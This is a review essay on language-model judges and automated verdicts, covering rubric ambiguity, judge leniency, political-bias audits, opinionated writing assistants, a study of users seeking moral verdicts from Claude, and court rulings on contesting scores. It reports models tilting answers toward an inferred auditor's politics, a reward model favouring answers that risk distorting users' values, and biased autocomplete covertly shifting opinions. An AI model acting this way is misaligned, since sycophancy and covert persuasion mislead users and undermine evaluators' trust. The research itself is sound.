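Many rubrics are much vaguer than a precedent, and require the model to decide whether a post is "harmful" or an applicant "qualified". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a model applies only one of a word's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the debate that people would normally have about it. When the model's criteria replace the user's and the result looks neutral, the paper calls this *normative smuggling*. For example, a manager who asks for the most qualified applicant might care about leadership, or about how well someone works in a team. If the model returns one name, she may take it as a fact and not notice that it depends on the model's criteria.

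Their main example of a judge is a grader OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. A judge model uses a detailed rubric to check ChatGPT's answers for faults such as personal political opinions, lopsided coverage and dismissal of the user's viewpoint, then assigns a bias score. The rubric relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", "valid justification" and "appropriate coverage", which people from different political traditions interpret differently.

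Suppose a user asks whether her city should cap rents, and ChatGPT gives three paragraphs to the case against and one to the case for. That split might be appropriate if coverage should reflect the balance of opinion among economists, but not if it should reflect opinion in the city or give each side equal space. The judge model must apply some such standard to score the answer, and the score does not show which one it applied.

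OpenAI could define appropriate coverage as equal space, but it would still have to decide which views deserve any space, such as whether to include the view that the city should confiscate empty apartments, and whether a 55 to 45 split is equal enough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a word has several meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has unclear boundaries. Definitions help mainly with ambiguity. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to earn lower bias scores, the judge's interpretation of "appropriate" would influence answers to people who had never heard of the rubric. Inviting the public to help write such rules would not remove the problem, because a model would still have to interpret them.

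Gur-Arieh and colleagues base this argument on the rubric's wording and do not show which meanings the grader applied. They cite a study by He and colleagues that tested judges directly by having several independently trained models apply principles that Anthropic had written for training its own models. The judges disagreed on 85 per cent of the scenarios about what counts as "humanity's benefit".

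Raad and colleagues measured how judge models resolve borderline cases. Human experts had classed 711 chatbot answers as only partially aligned with human rights, for example because an answer affirmed a right but supported a policy that undermined it. Four judge models had to call each answer either aligned or misaligned. Each judge's leniency score was the percentage of answers it called aligned minus the percentage it called misaligned.

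| Judge model | Leniency with instructions only | Leniency with four worked examples added |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | −24.6 | −17.9 |
| Gemini (Google) | −10.0 | −6.6 |
| Grok (xAI) | +5.8 | +17.3 |
| Fanar (Qatar) | +81.6 | +52.2 |

All four judges had the same instructions and cases. Adding examples changed their scores but not their ranking, which suggests that the differences come more from the models than from the wording. Fanar's extreme score partly reflects poor detection, because with instructions alone it also missed about three-quarters of the clear violations it agreed to judge. The other three were almost equally accurate on clear cases, scoring between 0.88 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their leniency on borderline cases differed by 30 points. A developer who tested them only on clear cases might think they were interchangeable.

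Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement among judges could be more worrying than disagreement, because it would create the illusion of a single correct reading. They have a point, but their account is hard to refute if agreement and disagreement both support it. A fairer test would be to give the judge each reasonable definition in turn. If the verdict changes, a person should choose the definition; otherwise, the ambiguity made no difference to that case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar method for content moderation, in which a model applies several paraphrases of a policy and people review any post that receives conflicting verdicts.

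### Whether measured values carry over to real verdicts

Researchers have measured models' political values mostly with questionnaires. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many such studies and concludes that most leading models lean left. But questionnaire results may predict other decisions poorly. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss political questionnaire and the proposals from actual Swiss referenda. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire but with centrist parties on the referenda. Two models voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, whether these were progressive or conservative.

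Answers can also depend on the language of the question and on who seems to be asking it. Barmettler found that a model from the French company Mistral gave consistent answers across languages 50 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models leaned left by default but moved to the right when the prompt presented the asker as a conservative Republican. Across the models, shifts to the right were eight times as large as shifts to the left. A researcher who reveals nothing about herself may therefore be partly measuring how a model answers the kind of person who usually gives it political questionnaires.

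In *Measuring the Machine*, Rebecca Johnson (2026) designed a method that accounts for variation in wording. She argues that evaluation should describe which values a model expresses instead of grading them against one ideal, an approach she calls *pluralist*. Her World Values Benchmark uses questions from the World Values Survey, which has polled people in many countries. The benchmark puts each question to a model in several paraphrases, records the probability of every possible answer, averages the results and corrects for the model's bias toward certain answer words. It then compares the resulting distribution with the answers people gave in each country. On whether people would object to having homosexual neighbors, the answers of a Google model from 2022 were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands.

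A comparison like this is more useful than a single ethics score because a buyer can see whose opinions a model resembles on a given question, though not whose opinions it should resemble. Averaging over paraphrases measures a general tendency, but a school that grades essays with one fixed prompt needs to know how the model behaves with that prompt.

A model's own answers also don't necessarily predict its verdicts as a judge. In Raad and colleagues' study, Fanar gave the fewest misaligned answers of the four chatbots (10 per cent) but was by far the most lenient judge. Gemini, which gave misaligned answers 36 per cent of the time, was the second-strictest. The study mostly used different versions of the chatbots to answer the questions and to judge the answers, which may explain some of this mismatch. Still, a developer who wants to know a judge's values should test how it judges.

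### Whether ethics can have an answer key

Measuring whether a judge's moral verdicts are correct requires comparing them with a *ground truth*, a set of correct answers. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that no such set is possible. Using an ethics benchmark means assuming that moral facts exist (*moral realism*) and that the benchmark's makers know what they are. Philosophers still dispute the first assumption. Emotivists think that moral claims express attitudes and can't be true or false, while error theorists think that all moral claims are false.

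Many developers have used moral dilemmas as test questions. In the best known, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. LaCroix and Luccioni object that philosophers designed such dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories, so the dilemmas have no right answer. They also criticize the use of data from the Moral Machine, an online game in which people choose whom a driverless car should spare. The data show what players say they prefer, which does not establish how a car should act. A manufacturer could still score well against the data and advertise its car as more ethical than a competitor's. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because people then have to ask whose values they are.

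This is a strong objection to calling a high-scoring model "ethical", and it applies to the way the Allen Institute first presented Delphi. But it does not rule out every useful test. Ethical theories that disagree about trolley problems agree that torturing someone for fun is wrong. An answer key limited to such cases would expose some very bad judges, though it wouldn't show much about how a model handles disputed cases. LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that no dataset can cover the rare situations in which mistakes do the most harm. They are right, but tests for driving and medicine have the same limitation.

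A benchmark can also avoid assuming moral facts by measuring agreement with a public document, as UDHRBench does with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But someone still has to interpret the document. Two of the researchers wrote the 1,124 questions and labelled the chatbots' answers, and they agreed on 82 per cent of the 270 answers they both checked. One question asks whether a state could justifiably detain someone who has made credible public death threats but has not committed any violence. The researchers counted "yes" as misaligned because, they say, Article 9 explicitly prohibits detaining people for what they might do. But Article 9 prohibits "arbitrary" arrest and detention, and people can reasonably disagree about whether detention over a credible death threat is arbitrary. The label for this question depends on how the researchers read that word, so a judge model that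 matches the label has matched their reading.

### Inspecting and rerunning a rubric

Defenders of language-model judges can reply, as defenders of other scoring programs do, that machines are easier to audit than people. Anyone with the rubric can read the scoring criteria, and anyone with access to the model can rerun it with one detail changed. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to score other models' answers about international conflicts for bias toward particular countries. To check whether the judge was itself biased, the study had a model from another developer rescore all the answers and tested the effect of hiding the countries' names. Both judges ranked the models consistently, and hiding the names changed the scores only slightly.

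The war crimes experiment supports this reply. None of the 31 human judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so those reasons did not reveal its influence. Researchers found it only by comparing judges who were given different versions of the case. Posner and Saran, however, could run GPT-4o on every version.

However, a rubric is only part of the standard. Someone could read OpenAI's entire rubric without learning what the judge model treats as appropriate coverage. Silva and colleagues list unreliable rationales among the known weaknesses of such judges, so asking the model to explain its verdict may not help. A single rerun can also mislead. In Posner and Saran's tests, GPT-4.1 tended to follow the precedent at one randomness setting and go against it at another. An auditor therefore needs many runs, and needs the developer to keep the same version of the model available.

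The people being judged rarely have access to the rubric or the model. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that aligning AI with human values is a problem of governance, which includes how affected communities can contest the way systems are evaluated. Dussert proposes having several judge models assess each case and sending the cases they disagree on to a person, but has not yet tested whether disagreement identifies the right cases. Even if it does, a job applicant's case would not reach a person if all the judges rejected the applicant because they shared a narrow idea of "qualified".

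## Experiments and usage studies on people who receive automated verdicts

When a case reaches a person, she can object to the values behind the verdict only if she notices them. Researchers have tested whether people notice the slant of a language model they are using, whether they come to share it, and whether a chance to object makes an automated decision seem fairer. Few of these studies checked whether an objection changed anything.

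### A writing assistant with an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how the text might continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its suggestions word by word. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society with about half of these participants, and argue the opposite with the rest. The researchers chose a strong slant to find out how much influence such an assistant could have.

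A writing assistant isn't an evaluation system, because it doesn't grade or rank anyone. But the researchers had put the opinion into the assistant themselves, so they could check whether users noticed it. This is much harder to check with a judge model whose values nobody chose on purpose.

Participants with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as those without an assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this, since participants on average wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Those who spent four to six minutes on the post still moved toward the assistant's view, about half as far as those who finished in under 160 seconds. Participants' stated opinions also shifted in a survey afterwards, where 45 per cent of those who had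 used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written unaided.

Few of the 1,000 or so people who used an assistant noticed its slant or its influence.

| | Assistant shared the participant's view | Assistant opposed the participant's view |
|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument | 34% | About 20% |

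The comparison between the columns is less reliable than it looks because the researchers asked people about their earlier opinion only at the end. Someone the assistant had persuaded may have remembered agreeing with it all along. Still, most people in both groups did not notice a slant that was designed to be strong.

If people mainly notice a slant that goes against them, an operator's approval is weak evidence that a verdict is neutral. A manager whose idea of a "qualified" applicant matches a model's criteria will see nothing odd in its shortlist. Rejected applicants are more likely to object to those criteria, but they may never see the shortlist.

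The experiment covered one topic, which the researchers picked partly because few people have entrenched views on it. The survey followed soon after the writing, so it can't show how long the change lasted. A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), reports the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the study's lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, says the team was surprised that neither warning participants about the bias nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift.

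This suggests that a label describing a model's values is unlikely to protect users from those values, though people could still learn from it what to challenge.

### When people keep their own answer

People sometimes reject software's suggestions. About one in four of the people with a writing assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and those who disagreed with it accepted fewer. Psychologists use the term *algorithm aversion* for the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than people.

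*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* measured how often people defer to an AI system. Participants judged whether 12 faces were on the whole more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a system that the researchers had biased. When the system disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 33 per cent of the time. This should somewhat reassure anyone who worries, as the control problem suggests, that operators approve whatever a program recommends.

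This is only partly reassuring, because the same study found that working with the biased system made people's own judgments more biased. Even a skeptical operator can pass on a program's bias. Suppose a caseworker reviews 300 files, and the program recommends flagging 90 that she would have cleared. If she rejects two-thirds of those recommendations, she still flags 30 people she would otherwise have cleared.

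*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested whether people repeat an AI system's errors after they stop using it. Volunteers classified images for a made-up medical diagnosis, with advice from a fictitious AI system that made noticeable errors. As the title indicates, they repeated those errors when they later worked alone.

Both studies concern errors on tasks with correct answers, though, so they don't establish whether people resist more or less when the disagreement is about values. People may defend a moral conviction more stubbornly than a guess about faces, but they also can't check a value judgment against the facts and discover that the machine was wrong.

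### People who ask a chatbot for moral verdicts

Many people directly ask language models for value judgments. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for this and related behavior in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

Some researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could tell her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment, or draft a public comment for her that does not express her position.

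Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential* distortion, where a conversation gives the chatbot an opportunity to replace the user's view with its own. Doctors have a similar power over patients, which disempowers a patient only if the doctor doesn't act in what the patient considers her best interest. The researchers counted distortion as *actual* only when the transcript contained some sign of it, such as a user regretting sending a message the chatbot wrote.

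Language models read the conversations, partly to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgments, "mild" meant the user occasionally asked for the chatbot's opinion but made the final decision. "Moderate" meant the user regularly relied on the chatbot to decide what was right or wrong, and "severe" meant the user systematically left moral judgment to it, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

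| Kind of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column covers conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Moderate cases were more common than severe ones, especially on personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Even the lowest rates involve many people. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, as the researchers assume for illustration, at least 10,000 would involve someone who systematically leaves moral judgment to it.

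Sharma and colleagues also analyzed summaries of 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting value judgments. Users nearly always asked for the verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely disputed the answer. The chatbot most often judged somebody's character, for instance by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". These users knew they were getting a value judgment, but they may not have realized that another sensible adviser could have judged the same story differently.

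The partner has a stronger complaint. The chatbot's verdict may end his relationship, but he doesn't know about it, and the chatbot has heard only one side. Nobody can appeal a judgment made in someone else's private chat. A friend who takes sides after one phone call treats him no better, although his partner's other friends might disagree with that friend.

The finding that no value judgments were actually distorted is hard to interpret, because the method could detect distortion only if the user expressed regret or resentment in the same conversation. Someone who had fully adopted the chatbot's values would have nothing to regret. The researchers say the result does not show that distortion never occurred. But a change of mind is not always a distortion, since a user who decides after a long conversation that she has been unfair to her sister may have heard a good argument.

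More than 95 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's ratings in a test were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Claude Opus 4.5 also came from the same family of models as the chatbot, so it may have overlooked verdicts that it would also have given.

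Users seem to like being told what is right. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential for distortion. Developers who train chatbots on such scores could unintentionally teach them to act as moral arbiters. The researchers allow for the more innocent explanation that many people simply want to defer to someone.

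In the feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since both the chatbots and the people who leave feedback may have changed.

### Explanations, human oversight and the right to appeal

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested three features that are supposed to make automated decisions fairer. They told 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had used a program to reject a loan application. Kim wanted the money for a house in half of the scenarios and for a holiday in the other half.

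Some participants read an explanation that gave the weight of each factor and described changes that would have led the bank to approve the loan. Some learned that a bank employee reviewed any low-confidence decision by the program. The last feature was an appeal. Kim could either object and send more information to whoever had made the decision, or ask a person to decide again using the original information. Other participants learned that no appeal was possible. The researchers assigned these features at random, and the combinations made 24 versions of the story.

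Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as fairer, and accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in those ratings that the other features did not explain. The right to appeal made people rate the procedure as fairer, and the corresponding figure was 14 per cent. Human oversight had no detectable effect on the procedure's overall rating, and a further test supported the conclusion that it had none. If anything, participants thought a procedure involving an employee was slightly less consistent and more biased. Yet when the researchers invited comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement. Some wanted a person to make every final decision, which the employee in the story did not do.

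The effect of appeals is less impressive than it seems. The fairness rating averaged seven questions, and most of the improvement came from one about whether Kim could get the decision corrected. People who have just read that there is an appeal will naturally answer yes. Two other questions, answered on a scale from −3 to 3, were about whether Kim had a voice in the process and any influence over the outcome.

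| What Kim could do after the rejection | Voice | Influence over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a person to decide again | −0.65 | −1.30 |

An appeal made the scores less negative, but on average people still thought Kim had little voice or influence. They may have been right. Before the main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues had asked 58 other people what they would want to contest about a rejected home loan. Twenty-eight named the factors the bank used and the weight it gave them, and ten named the use of AI. Both kinds of appeal offered to Kim challenged only the verdict, and neither would have changed the bank's factors for anyone else.

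*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020), an earlier experiment on social media, gave a large group of people an unfavorable decision by an automated moderation system and compared several ways of appealing with no appeal at all. None of the appeal designs made people find the system fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. *AppealMod* (2023), a later study of appeals on Reddit, points out that the participants were responding to hypothetical scenarios and that nothing they wrote could change the outcome.

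The two experiments may be compatible. Yurrita's participants read that Kim had a right to appeal and never learned how an appeal turned out, while Vaccaro's wrote appeals that failed. People may value a right to appeal until they use it and lose. Testing this would require an experiment in which some appeals succeed.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people used their appeals to dispute the decision about their own post. Without being prompted, they also questioned the purpose of moderating content and the idea of automating it, and criticized the whole system as inconsistent. Ordinary users can evidently question the standard behind a decision that goes against them, even if few would notice a slant in a writing assistant's suggestions. An appeals office that can only restore a post or leave it deleted cannot act on most of those arguments.

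### Perceived fairness and actual power

A system can seem fairer without giving people more power over it. Vaccaro's dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems* (2020), reports that settings for controlling a news feed made users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. A company that judged its appeals process by satisfaction surveys could therefore get good results from an appeal button that has no effect. An interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) similarly said that efforts to improve moderation are often "orthogonal" to efforts to improve how people see it.

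Conversely, people may give little credit to a process that gives them real influence. They tend to judge a procedure partly by whether they like the result, so a low fairness rating may mean only that the person lost. Yurrita and colleagues used a fictional customer for this reason. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) compared decisions by paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of users, and found that agreeing with the outcome mattered more to people than who had made the decision.

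Giving people real control does seem to help. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide things among their members. People who could correct or appeal the result found it fairer. But members of a small group can renegotiate among themselves, whereas a bank customer or welfare claimant faces an institution with its own interests.

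Most participants in these experiments also had little to lose. Yurrita's volunteers were paid 12 dollars an hour and spent a median of less than eight minutes on a stranger's loan. Someone whose own mortgage is at stake might read the explanation more carefully, or be too distressed to read it at all. The volunteers all spoke English and lived in wealthy countries, so the results may not apply to people with different expectations of banks and officials.

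Studies of people affected by real decisions are less controlled than experiments but closer to the problem. *Fair and Responsible AI* cites research by Myers West on social media users who tried to challenge moderation decisions. The users complained of unclear instructions, unanswered appeals and no way to reach a human being. Are's *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* covers people who had lost posts or whole accounts, including activists, sex educators and sex workers, and reports worrying loopholes in the platforms' automated appeals. Such studies attract people with grievances, so they can't show how often appeals fail, but they do show obstacles that an experiment with a working appeal form leaves out.

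Even a successful appeal may leave the standard unchanged. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook's automated checks for real names repeatedly suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, and many others appealed their suspensions, but Facebook kept using the same checks and changed the process only after the users took their complaint to the press.

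## Court cases and legal rights to challenge an automated judgment

Facebook could ignore its suspended users until journalists took an interest. A court can force an institution to respond, but only to complaints that the law recognizes. In the best-known American and European cases, people had the most success when they asked to check the facts or the calculation behind an automated judgment. Judges were much less willing to let them dispute the standard behind it.

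### Loomis and the secret risk score

In February 2013, Michael Vang fired a shotgun from a stolen car into a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. *Algorithms and Autonomy*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, recounts that he and Eric Loomis then crashed the car and fled on foot. Loomis said he had joined Vang only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and prosecutors dropped the three most serious ones on the understanding that the judge could still consider them. The judge also received a report with Loomis's COMPAS risk scores, which were high on all three scales (pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending). Citing the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, the judge ruled out probation and imposed six years in prison and five under supervision.

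In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his arguments.

Loomis first argued that he could not check the accuracy of his scores. Defendants in Wisconsin may review the report a judge uses so that they can correct it. His report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 arrests, and he could check those. But Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not find out how much each answer counted or how the program turned the answers into scores. The court thought it was enough that he could verify the answers and offer other evidence that the scores were wrong.

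This allowed Loomis to correct the facts but gave him only a weak way to challenge the score. For instance, COMPAS takes employment into account, but a defendant who tells the judge he has a steady job can't say whether the score already reflects it, so the judge can't tell whether to adjust the score.

Loomis also objected that the score described a group rather than him. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision would score medium or high for risk of violence even if he had never committed a violent offense. It expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases. The court said judges should use similar discretion. A defendant can therefore argue that he is an exception, but the judge decides.

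His third argument challenged the standard's use of gender. Loomis believed COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared men with men and women with women. The court concluded that using gender made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not shown the judge relied on gender. Accuracy doesn't settle whether an input is fair, as CNAF recognized when it dropped nationality from its score. The US Supreme Court had also refused to let Oklahoma set a higher age for men than for women to buy weak beer, despite statistics about young men's drinking. But that ruling concerned equal protection, a separate constitutional claim that Loomis had not made.

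The Wisconsin court did restrict how judges use the score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live under supervision. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
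- some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
- the corrections department was meant to use COMPAS for treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt a score but no guidance on how much to discount it. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders does not know whether to treat a Black defendant's 8 as a 7 or a 4. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

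Loomis's case was a poor test of the issue. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had not mentioned COMPAS. A defendant whose sentence clearly depended on the score would have had a stronger case.

### Houston's teacher scores

Nine Houston teachers and their union sued the school district in 2014 over EVAAS, the program that rated them by their students' test results. Its maker, SAS, compared the progress of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. With a standard error of 1.5, a teacher whose students fell 3.1 points short of average progress would score −2.07 and be placed in the lowest category, while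 one whose students fell 2.9 points short would score −1.93 and would not. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the school district asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas to rule in its favor without a trial. Judge Stephen Smith did so on every claim but one.

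| What the teachers claimed | Level of contest | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| They could not check whether their scores were correct | Facts and verdict | Could go to trial |
| The scores had no rational connection to employing effective teachers | Standard | Rejected |
| The system was too vague to show them how to improve | Standard | Rejected |
| The district made supervisors match their classroom ratings to the scores | Standard | Rejected |

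The surviving claim was that teachers could not check how their scores were calculated. SAS kept its software secret even from the district, which did not verify the scores and admitted that no teacher could reproduce her own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, although he had far more access to the code than any teacher. Smith noted that a teacher would need everyone's data to check her score, because the scores depended on one another.

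Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court held that this denied them due process. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because chemists agree on how to detect cocaine, but researchers still argue about how to measure a teacher's effectiveness.

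That disagreement did not help the teachers challenge the standard itself. The constitutional test requires only a rational connection between a policy and a legitimate goal, and one of the teachers' own experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. Smith concluded that governments may use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". Another complaint, reported by Education Week (2017), was that the method put teachers of high-achieving students and of students still learning English at risk of lower scores. A method could have that flaw and still be constitutional under this test.

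The case settled before trial. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge those scores. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to recommend changes to teacher appraisals. The local union's president said the settlement ended such dismissals in practice, because no contractor was able and willing to meet the court's requirements.

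The teachers removed a standard of good teaching from dismissal decisions by successfully arguing that they could not check how their scores were calculated. If SAS or a competitor published its formula and supplied the data, the district could use the same standard again, and the teachers could oppose it only with the panel's recommendations.

### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person state their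 view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

A company could try to avoid these duties by producing a score and letting someone else act on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took roughly that position after a woman known as OQ failed to get a loan. She asked what information it held on her and demanded that it delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided whom to do business with.

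*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, gave the EU's top court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), its first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

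The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court closed this gap by considering how much the score influences the bank's decision. Article 22 still applies to the score when a bank employee signs every refusal, if she almost always follows the score. This approach fits the evidence on operators better than the Wisconsin court's confidence in judicial discretion does.

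The judges did not say how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. It is also unclear how their reasoning applies to a score like CNAF's, which affects whom the agency investigates rather than whom it pays. A claimant would have to show that an investigation affects her as significantly as a refused loan, and even if she did, French law might authorize the score.

Article 22 mainly lets people challenge individual decisions. Its right to human intervention does not include a right to a different rule, so a reviewer can hear OQ's side and still apply the same cut-off. The law also constrains the rule itself. According to the CJEU, a national law that authorizes automated decisions must require appropriate statistical methods and measures against discrimination. Regulators can enforce these requirements for everyone, whereas a person contesting a decision about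 her can do so only indirectly.

### What a company has to explain

A mobile phone company refused to give a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit assessment. The credit firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm had not explained the assessment properly, but the firm sent nothing more, and Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling.

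CK went to court again. An expert the Vienna court appointed said the firm should disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor and a list of other scores calculated under the same rule, so that she could check its answer. The court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) holds that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK, the person assessed, how far different personal data would have changed the result. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the national court must still decide the dispute.

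The explanation is meant to help people contest the decision, so this right supports challenges to the facts and the verdict. Explaining what would have changed the result resembles what Huang and Grote call recourse, but it can also expose the standard. The expert thought the relevant data included CK's date of birth, address and sex. If the firm had to tell her that she would have passed with a different address, she would learn that it judged people partly by where they lived and could take that to a regulator or a newspaper.

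Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU ruled that a company must show the allegedly secret material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

### Article 86, Britain and California

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 may not, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision. It covers most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, including many used for hiring, grading students, credit scoring and public benefits. If a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements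 of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It entitles her only to an explanation, so she would need another law to get the decision reviewed, let alone the standard behind it.

A 2026 amendment made it less clear when this right takes effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86, which contains the right, is in a different chapter from those duties, so a rejected applicant could argue that it has applied since August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The employer could reply that the right depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is part of the postponed rules.

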